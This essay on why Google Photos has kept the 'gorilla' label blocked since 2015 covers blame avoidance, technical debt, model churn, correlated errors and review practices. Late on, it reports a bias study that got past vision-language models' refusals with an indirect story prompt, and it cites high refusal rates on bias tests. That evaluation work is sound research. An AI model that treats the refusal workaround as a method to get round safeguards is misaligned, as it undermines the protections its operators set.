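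*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics. It reports that promotions at technology companies depended on launching products and improving company-wide measures such as revenue or monthly users. Restoring one label would hardly count as a launch, and it would not noticeably change either measure.

Another of the study's findings fits the model less well. The people who took personal risks were those who tried to delay a product, not those who let one through. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. An approver under that pressure may be too willing to release a new feature and still be too cautious about an old label, because only the launch earns credit.

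Conditions have since improved in some companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, more routine fairness testing and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some staff have performance targets for documenting how models behave. A company with a database of reported failures could at least find out why a label had disappeared.

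More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and some recent ones report that nobody was clearly responsible for the documentation. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they may describe American and European companies better than others. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners about what had made companies take the work more seriously. They found many conflicting factors and no method that was guaranteed to succeed.

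### How teams patch faults

In its 2023 report on photo apps, The New York Times described walling off a faulty feature as common in the industry. Its other example was Microsoft, which had limited how people could use its Bing search engine's chatbot after it started inappropriate conversations.

Several teams in the study by Holstein and colleagues made many local "band-aid" fixes instead of looking for the root cause, because they feared side effects. A developer of image-captioning software said that after a fairness fix, users noticed if their own results had become worse, even when the team's measurements had improved. But the patches had side effects too, since censoring particular outputs, or the responses to particular inputs, sometimes harmed other groups of users. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) gives a more recent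 example. A model that avoids every topic related to children is harder to misuse, but child-safety experts can't use it in their work.

One captioning team found a better patch for software that often labelled female doctors "nurse". It replaced both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional", which kept captions true but made them vaguer. The team then had little reason to train the software to distinguish the two jobs, so a good patch can also stay in place after it is no longer needed.

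In some settings, patching is not the usual response. About a fifth of the survey respondents said their teams had tried to correct a fairness problem, and 73% of these had collected more training data. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found a similar preference among public software projects that used fairness libraries, where 37.9% adjusted the data before training and 17.2% adjusted the model's outputs afterwards. But developers who install a fairness library have already decided to work on the problem, and they usually need the output they are correcting.

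People concerned with AI safety have argued over what such patches reveal about machine learning. Some say its practitioners try fixes until something seems to work and then move on, so a hidden fault could survive into a far more powerful system, where it might do much more damage. Others say they do this only where the results don't immediately matter. For example, some image generators failed to produce whole classes of picture, but users who wanted a few attractive images may not have cared. Google, by contrast, was very cautious with the system that controls the cooling of its data centres.

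Uber's self-driving test cars are a strong counterexample to the second view. After one of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that when the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software could not reliably tell danger from safety, and the engineers worked around this weakness even though mistakes could kill.

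The gorilla label fits a narrower claim, that companies patch a fault rather than repair it when they can do without the function the patch removes. The insult was serious, but few users missed being able to search for gorillas. Google repaired the Nest camera, which could hardly do without the label "animal". Uber's delay shows that engineers can misjudge how much they lose with a patch.

### Blame for acting and blame for doing nothing

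Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from inaction, a tendency called omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that could kill children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could also kill some of them. Many were unwilling to vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less likely to kill than the disease. Later researchers have disputed how common the bias is in decisions about vaccines.

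If an approver restores a label and it goes wrong, people can point to that decision. Leaving the label blocked does a small harm to each of many users, who can't find their photos, but involves no new action to blame. If colleagues and journalists share the bias toward judging harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, the approver is right to expect more blame for restoring the label.

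The same reasoning seems to predict that Google would have done nothing in June 2015, but it acted within hours. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) offer an explanation in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. They asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. If the team lost again, people expected a coach who had changed nothing to feel more regret than one who had changed the team. After a failure, doing nothing can look worse than acting. Google had just failed publicly in 2015, which made a block the safe choice. After a few years without another scandal, leaving the block in place was safer.

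Political scientists have studied the same motive in government. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One strategy he described was passing the decision to someone else. An approver can do this by asking for one more test or sending the question to another committee while the label stays blocked. None of this research was about software companies, so it makes the model more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

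Safeguards against reckless launches can add to the imbalance. Rakova et al. also held a workshop, where several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto an AI system and thought it crucial that nobody could overrule a decision to stop. Such a veto protects the public from a company that puts sales first, but it also makes a system easier to stop than to restart, unless somebody has equal authority to reopen the question.

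### No owner and no complaints

Companies can also lose track of why they blocked a label. The ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues complained about frequent reorganisations. One intern had three managers in three months and could not access the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects. After a few such changes, a blocklist entry may be the only record of the original decision. An engineer who finds "chimpanzee" there, with no explanation or expiry date, can't tell whether it is safe to remove and risks nothing by leaving it there.

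*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described the general problem in 2015, the year of the gorilla scandal. Technical debt is the extra work engineers face later because of decisions that save them time now. The paper reports that engineers often treat a system's settings as an afterthought. In a mature system, the settings can take up far more lines than the code. The paper doesn't discuss blocklists, but a blocklist is one of these settings.

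"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends periodically reviewing old experimental code to see what can be removed. It cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. An engineer could also see that loss as a reason never to switch anything old back on.

Users give the company little reason to revisit a blocked label. Someone who sees a wrong label may share a screenshot, but someone who gets no results for "monkey" will probably assume the search is poor and scroll to the photo. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Interviewees said they often learned of these problems from complaints or the press. A fault that produces few complaints can therefore last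 for years.

A block also distorts the evidence about demand. If 10,000 people a day search for "monkey" when the block begins, and half of those remaining give up each year, about 310 people a day will still be searching for it after five years. A manager who checks the search logs then could easily conclude that hardly anyone wants the label.

Blocking a label may also deprive the company of data it could use for a repair. Sculley and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a model influences the data that its later versions learn from. If a photo app learns from users' clicks and corrections, hiding a label stops the app from collecting any for that label. Engineers can still collect test pictures on purpose, but that costs money.

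### Other software that relies on the block

Other teams may build features that work only because the label is missing. Suppose that several years after the block, a team creates an automatic slideshow that uses the stored labels as titles. The team never has to consider what would happen if the title "Gorillas" appeared over a family picture, because no photo has that label. If another team then restores the label for search, the slideshow will start using it too.

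Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Before lifting a block, engineers would have to find all of these programs, which is hard in a large company unless it has restricted access to the output from the start.

Patches that depend on a model's scores can make it harder to improve the model. For example, a filter might hide "gorilla" whenever the score for "person" is above 0.3. With the old model, a dark and blurred picture of a man scores 0.35 for "person", so the filter hides the label. A new model is better at separating people from other things, but all its scores are lower, so the same picture scores 0.25 and the filter lets the insulting label through.

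A model update can change the scores that a filter relies on. Engineers who know the filter exists could reset it with every update to keep it working. Sculley and colleagues warn that when corrections pile up on one another, improving any single part can make the whole system worse, a wider problem they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A plain block on a word ignores the scores, so model updates never force anyone to review it.

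### Updates that move the errors

The next retraining may undo even a careful repair. Predictive churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example in which the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. The two could disagree on as few as 1% of cases, if the new model keeps every right answer the old one gave, or as many as 19%, if they never make the same mistake.

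The 19% is the sum of the two error rates, 10% and 9%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn cannot exceed this sum, since two models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Engineers can't tell from accuracy alone how close a pair of models comes to this limit, so they have to compare the models' predictions.

The number of people insulted by a label can grow each time the classifier is replaced, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose an app holds 100 billion photos of people and its classifier wrongly labels 100 of them "gorilla", an error rate of one in a billion. If the company switches to a new version that has the same error rate but makes its mistakes on different photos, another 100 get the label. After five versions, the total could be 500.

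Even a much more accurate model can introduce new errors. Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152. The newer model got about 3% of the images wrong that the older one had labelled correctly. They also point out that software companies update their models only sporadically, because new errors can break other programs that process the output.

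An approver who restores a label is therefore partly vouching for models that nobody has trained yet. Engineers can reduce that risk by keeping the previous model alongside the new one and combining their predictions. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023), this reduced churn more than the other methods tried, but the company has to keep running both models.

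Another aid, which takes fewer resources, is to predict which answers are likely to change after retraining. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes training a second model on a resampled version of the same data and checking where it disagrees with the first. On eight chemistry datasets, the predictions flagged as most suspect included between 48% and 83% of those that changed after retraining. If the method worked as well on photos, testers could use it to decide which ones to check first. It would still miss at least a sixth of the changes, which is a lot when a single error can cause a scandal.

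### Three explanations for Google's block

The block in Google Photos may have lasted because the classifier still makes the error, because Google has rightly judged that the label isn't worth the risk, or because nobody has reviewed the block since. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is still there | Google's tests find too many errors, and the label returns once a model passes | Google has published no error rate |
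| The block is a sound standing judgement | Staff review the block, match it to the risk and carry it over to new products | Google widened the block and gave a reason for it, but published no figures or review |
| Nobody has looked again | The list never changes, new products lack it and staff cannot explain it | The list grew, and Google could explain it |

Complete neglect is the least likely of the three. Google blocked more animals between 2018 and 2023, so somebody must have reconsidered the list at least once. Google Lens seems to have had a similar restriction. When The New York Times tested it in 2023, it suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon or an orangutan. For the gorilla it returned pictures of other gorillas, so the software could evidently match the animal, and Google was probably blocking the name.

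However, staff can revise a list of blocked words without retesting the classifier. Google may have added "baboon" as a precaution and never measured how often its newer models mistake people for apes. In that case, staff would have maintained the block without checking whether it was still necessary.

The fault certainly still exists in the sense that no classifier is perfect. But neither the published tests of other models nor Lens's success with the gorilla can show whether it is still common enough to justify the block.

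Google's stated reason, that the benefit did not outweigh the risk, favours the second explanation. It is weak evidence, because a spokesman could say the same whether the company had reviewed the decision the week before or had not examined it for years.

An approver who fears blame would act much like one who soundly judges the risk of error, since both would keep the label blocked. They would act differently if the risk of blame fell but the risk of error did not, for instance if a competitor showed the label for years without a scandal. Amazon Photos returned primates in 2023, and Google had not followed by then, but one competitor with imprecise results would not have reassured a nervous approver much.

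Google's internal records could show which explanation is right. A recent test with an error rate above a stated limit would support the first, and a dated review that weighed current figures would support the second. If the last measurement dated from 2015, the third would be largely right, even though the list had grown since. From the outside, it seems most plausible that Google made a defensible decision in 2015 and later extended it, and that nobody since has had much to gain from paying for a test of whether the block is still needed.

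The same explanation may not apply to other cases. Microsoft withdrew its gender label because of concerns that greater accuracy would not resolve, so a standing judgement is the best explanation there. It is uncertain whether Facebook's topic prompts stayed off, but if they did, any of the three reasons could explain it.

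## Choices between a permanent block and a full repair

A company that has blocked a label has other options before engineers can prove an error rate of one in a billion. It can show the label on some photos and hide it on others, replace it with a vaguer word, test it where users can't see it, or let users switch it on.

### Hiding the label when a person may be in the picture

Conditional suppression hides a risky label when a second model, the person detector, finds that someone may be in the photo. The protection depends on how often the detector misses the person in the photos that the classifier gets wrong:

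wrong labels shown = classifier's wrong labels × share of those photos in which the detector misses the person.

This example again assumes 600 million photos of people a day, and its other figures are invented. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one in 10 million of these photos "gorilla", or 60 a day, and the detector misses 2% of people. If the detector's misses were independent of the classifier's errors, users would see 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 wrong labels a day.

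Now suppose that 1% of the photos are dark, blurred or taken from an odd angle, and that both models do much worse on these.

| Photos of people | Number a day | Wrong "gorilla" labels | Share of people the detector misses | Wrong labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 594 million | 6 | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| Dark, blurred or at an odd angle | 6 million | 54 | 50% | 27 |
| All | 600 million | 60 | 2% | 27 |

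The detector is as good overall as before, but users see 27 wrong labels a day instead of 1.2. The filter stops just over half of the errors, rather than the 98% expected from its 2% miss rate.

Engineers could easily overlook this if they only checked whether the two models' errors were correlated. In the example the correlation is only about 0.001, because the classifier's errors are so rare. Even if the detector missed the person in all 60 photos, the correlation would be only about 0.002. A better check is to collect the classifier's errors and count how many get past the detector. A week would produce about 420 errors, enough to estimate the share that get past to within five percentage points.

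Engineers can also make the detector more sensitive, so that it hides the label at any sign of a person. But gorillas have faces, shoulders and hands, so a very sensitive detector would hide the label on many gorillas too.

### Why both models may fail on the same photo

Researchers have repeatedly found that different models make mistakes on the same inputs. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 for models from the same family, which have similar designs and training, and 0.53 for models from different families. On one set of questions, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent models.

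Buying the detector from another company may help less than engineers hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families barely reduced shared errors. In the paper's tests of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, a second probe exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better probe's mistakes. Greater accuracy may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong.

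*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) gives some reason to try a different design. Two convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, made strongly correlated errors on small pictures of everyday objects, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other types of model. The researchers trained the models on just 2,000 pictures and did not try to make them accurate, so the result may not carry over to a finished product.

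None of these studies paired a person detector with an animal classifier, but each has been studied separately. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, 2025) tested person detectors on a new collection of 10,318 pictures, all taken with consent. One widely used detector did worse when less of the body was visible. When most of the body was visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. The detectors did better on darker-skinned people in this collection and on lighter-skinned people in an older one, so a company that tested its filter on only one collection could easily misjudge whom the filter protects.

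Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, ran CLIP and similar models on cropped faces from videos of more than 5,500 people. The models gave far fewer harmful labels, most often primates, to people in face masks. Masks may also make faces harder to detect, so missed faces and harmful labels would not coincide in this case. Darkness and blur could still cause both errors.

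The errors in that study also recurred for the same people, and 245 people (4.4%) got harmful labels in every one of their videos. If a detector tended to miss one of these people, conditional suppression would do little to help that person, however well it worked on average.

### A broader label

Software can also replace a doubtful label with a broader one. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, arrange labels in a tree, with "Labrador" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A broad label's score is the sum of the scores of the specific labels beneath it. The software starts at the most likely specific label and moves up the tree until a label's score meets the threshold.

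Suppose a blurred photo of a man scores 0.40 for "gorilla", 0.25 for "chimpanzee", 0.05 for other animals and 0.30 for "person". Adding the scores within each broader category gives 0.65 for "great ape", 0.70 for "animal" and 1.00 for "living thing". At a threshold of 0.6, the software labels the man "great ape". At 0.7, it labels him "animal", which is still an insult. Above 0.7, it labels him "living thing", which is harmless but useless for search.

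A high threshold could still allow a useful label for photos of real gorillas. If one scores 0.98 for "animal", a threshold of 0.95 keeps that label, while the photo of the man is labeled only "living thing". But the method can't correct a confident mistake, such as a photo of a person that scores 0.97 for "gorilla". In one of the classifiers that Goren and colleagues tested, broader labels cut the error rate from 13% to 4%, which is still far too high when the error is this insulting.

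The design of the label tree also matters, because Goren and colleagues count any label above the true one as correct. In a tree taken from biology, people are primates, so "primate" on a portrait would count as correct. To prevent this, engineers would have to separate people from animals near the top of the tree and measure that decision directly. *H²EDL* (2026) offers a way to do this by having the model estimate its uncertainty at each level.

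### Testing the label out of sight, then on a few users

Before restoring a label, a company can run the repaired classifier without showing users the results, as in the earlier example of a test on 3 billion photos. If the company also records the person detector's decisions, reviewers can count the errors that would have got through both models. Testing each model separately cannot provide that count.

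The count covers only the photos that arrive during the test. A one-week test in spring, for example, would include few Halloween costumes. The engineers also have to keep other programs from displaying the recorded labels.

The company can then release the label to a small group. This works well for common faults, since a few thousand people are enough to show that a search is slow. Android Authority's *Ask Photos in Google Photos was so slow* (2025) reports that Google, citing speed, quality and user experience, paused the rollout of Ask Photos in June 2025 while it was still "at very small numbers".

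Limited releases are not enough to find a very rare insulting label. In the running example, a release to 1% of users would cover about 6 million photos of people a day. At an error rate of one in a billion, it would produce one wrong label every 167 days on average. Several months without an error would therefore be weak evidence that the label was safe for everyone, although they would rule out an error rate of one in a million.

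### Letting users decide

A company could keep the "gorilla" label off by default and let users turn it on, with a warning that the software sometimes makes offensive mistakes. Google already lets users switch between Ask Photos and classic search, as Mangalam (2026) describes in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*. Twitter went further by leaving cropping to the people who posted the pictures.

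The user who turns the label on may not be the person insulted by its errors. Google says on its help page that classic search can include photos from shared albums. Someone who switched on "gorilla" to find safari photos could therefore see a friend's child among the results, though neither the friend nor the child had agreed to the risk. The setting would still greatly reduce the number of errors people see, because few users would turn it on.

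### Word blocks and the searches for cannabis

Cannabis searches in Google Photos show how little a blocklist can cover. In August 2026, Android Authority reported a Reddit user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" found nothing. When the user typed "hemp", the pictures appeared. Searches for "beer" and "alcohol" worked normally.

The software could evidently find the photos, so poor recognition is an unlikely explanation. Android Authority suspected Gemini's safety filters, which may have treated a search as a chatbot request. But the user said classic search, which doesn't use Gemini, failed too. The cause is unconfirmed, because the report relies on this one user's account and Google had not commented when it was published. The restriction may be fairly recent, since Android Police (2018) found that a search for "420", slang for cannabis, brought up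 relevant pictures.

A gap like this is hard to avoid in open-vocabulary search because "hemp" and "cannabis" have similar embeddings and so return much the same photos. Someone looking for photos of gorillas could likewise search for "silverback" or the word for gorilla in another language.

Engineers could instead refuse any search whose embedding is close to that of a blocked word. That would block searches for "hemp", and perhaps also for "rope" or "herb garden". They would have to choose and test a cut-off, which a simple word list doesn't require.

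A blocklist with gaps still prevents most insulting labels like the one Alciné found, because people searching for animal pictures, unlike many of Grok's users, are not trying to get around the block.

### What a block costs, and the replies

Most users would barely miss being able to search for gorillas, but a primatologist or zookeeper loses one of the most useful words for sorting their pictures. They can add the word to captions and search for it in quotation marks, which Google's help page says finds exact matches in captions and file names. This would help only if Google's blocklist doesn't apply to quoted words, which nobody seems to have tested.

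A block can also leave the fault in place elsewhere. In the study by Hazirbas and colleagues, the models gave harmful labels to 72.9% of the darkest-skinned people and 21.6% of the lightest-skinned. The test exaggerated both figures. It counted a picture as harmfully labelled if most of a model's top five guesses were harmful, but only two of the roughly 1,000 labels, "people" and "face", clearly described a person, so a model could rank those two first and still be counted. The relative gap between the groups is more informative, and it was wider for BLIP-2, a newer model that did better on standard tests (44.5% against 6.7%).

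Developers also use such models for work that users never see. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines the use of CLIP to choose training pictures for other models. The paper's hypothesis is that CLIP's biases affect which pictures it keeps. Blocking a word in a photo app would not change that selection.

Like a block, a repair doesn't reach every product. Google's work on the Nest camera probably did little for Google Photos. But a team that attempts a repair has to measure the fault, which a team that blocks a word may never do, and the results can warn other teams. A company can make up for missing measurements by listing every product that uses the model and testing each one.

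Users can't tell why a blocked search fails. WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2026), an advice column, explains that Google Photos leaves out pictures when it isn't confident enough about every part of a search, such as "dolphins in Greece". Someone whose search is blocked may assume this is why, or that their photos are gone. A short notice that Photos doesn't support the search would remove the confusion. Newspapers have been reporting the gorilla block since 2018, so the company has less reason to worry that a notice would draw attention to an old scandal.

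Blocks and refusals also make outside tests harder. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried four existing bias tests, with questions such as whether the person in a picture was a chief executive or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the questions, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Refusing such questions is sensible, but it leaves testers with few answers to measure.

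Hirota and colleagues got around the refusals by attaching a photo as if it showed the user and asking for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and all 20 showed some bias. The stories were more often about mechanics when the photo showed a man and about nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender bias in its stories, and the worst open model scored 48.0.

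Outsiders can use indirect tests to find bias in a model that refuses direct questions. But these tests can't show how often a photo app would label people as gorillas if the label weren't blocked. For auditors to measure that, the company would have to let them see the classifier's scores before the block removes the label.

### A block that someone can review

Many of these costs grow because nobody returns to the decision, for the reasons of credit and blame described earlier. A company can make a review more likely by recording a few facts when it blocks a label. An entry for "gorilla" might look like this:

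| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | The app labelled photos of a Black man "gorilla" in June 2015. The error report and test pictures are on file. |
| Scope | The label, album titles and search words in every language, in both classic search and Ask Photos |
| Owner | The head of photo search |
| Review date | Every 12 months, and whenever the classifier changes |
| Test that would lift the block | A 95% upper bound of one wrong label per billion photos of people, met separately for each skin-tone group with the person detector running |

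The owner should be a job role rather than a named person, so that the responsibility remains when people leave. If nobody reviews the entry in time, the block should stay on and a more senior manager should be told about the delay. If the entry expired automatically, the insult could return because a reviewer was away. The test matters most, because a reviewer with no new measurement has little choice but to renew the block. The company can still decide that the test is too expensive, but it then has to record that decision and the price.

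Google has sometimes published part of this information. When it paused Ask Photos, it gave its reasons and said roughly how far the release had gone. In another case, only the scope became known. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* had to infer from the features' use of face grouping that state consent laws might be the cause, and its readers could not tell what would have to change before the features arrived.

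Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system already in use that breaks the Act's requirements to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must investigate the causes immediately. The article sets no date for reviewing a disabled system and no test for switching it back on.

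These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 20 will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law. Ordinary photo search is unlikely to count as high-risk, so keeping a record like the one described above would probably be voluntary.

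### When hiding a label is dangerous

Someone who can't find a picture of a gorilla loses a few minutes, but a missing label in medicine can do far more harm. Goren and colleagues describe an imaginary brain scan on which a classifier gives three kinds of malignant tumour a score of 0.33 each. Software that requires a score of 0.5 would return no label, and the patient might wait for treatment. The broader label "malignant" scores 0.99 and would alert a doctor at once. The broader label helps here because it keeps the most urgent information, but labelling a portrait "animal" would still be insulting.

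Both showing and hiding the label "gun" can do harm. In a photo app, a company could block the label after an error like the one with the thermometer, and few people would suffer. In a school's security camera, the same block would let a real gun pass unnoticed, while a false alarm could send armed police to a pupil holding a phone. The camera's maker can't avoid the problem by blocking the label, so it has to measure both kinds of error and have a person check the alarms.

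Under the amended AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, such as risks to health. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends largely on how its provider describes it. A home camera sold for convenience might fall outside the definition even if its owner relies on it to spot intruders.

A company that disables an output in such a setting has to replace it, for example by having a radiologist read every scan or by making a self-driving car slow down for any object it can't identify. It also has to tell users that the output is off, because a hospital that didn't know could take the absence of a "malignant" label as a sign that a patient doesn't have cancer.
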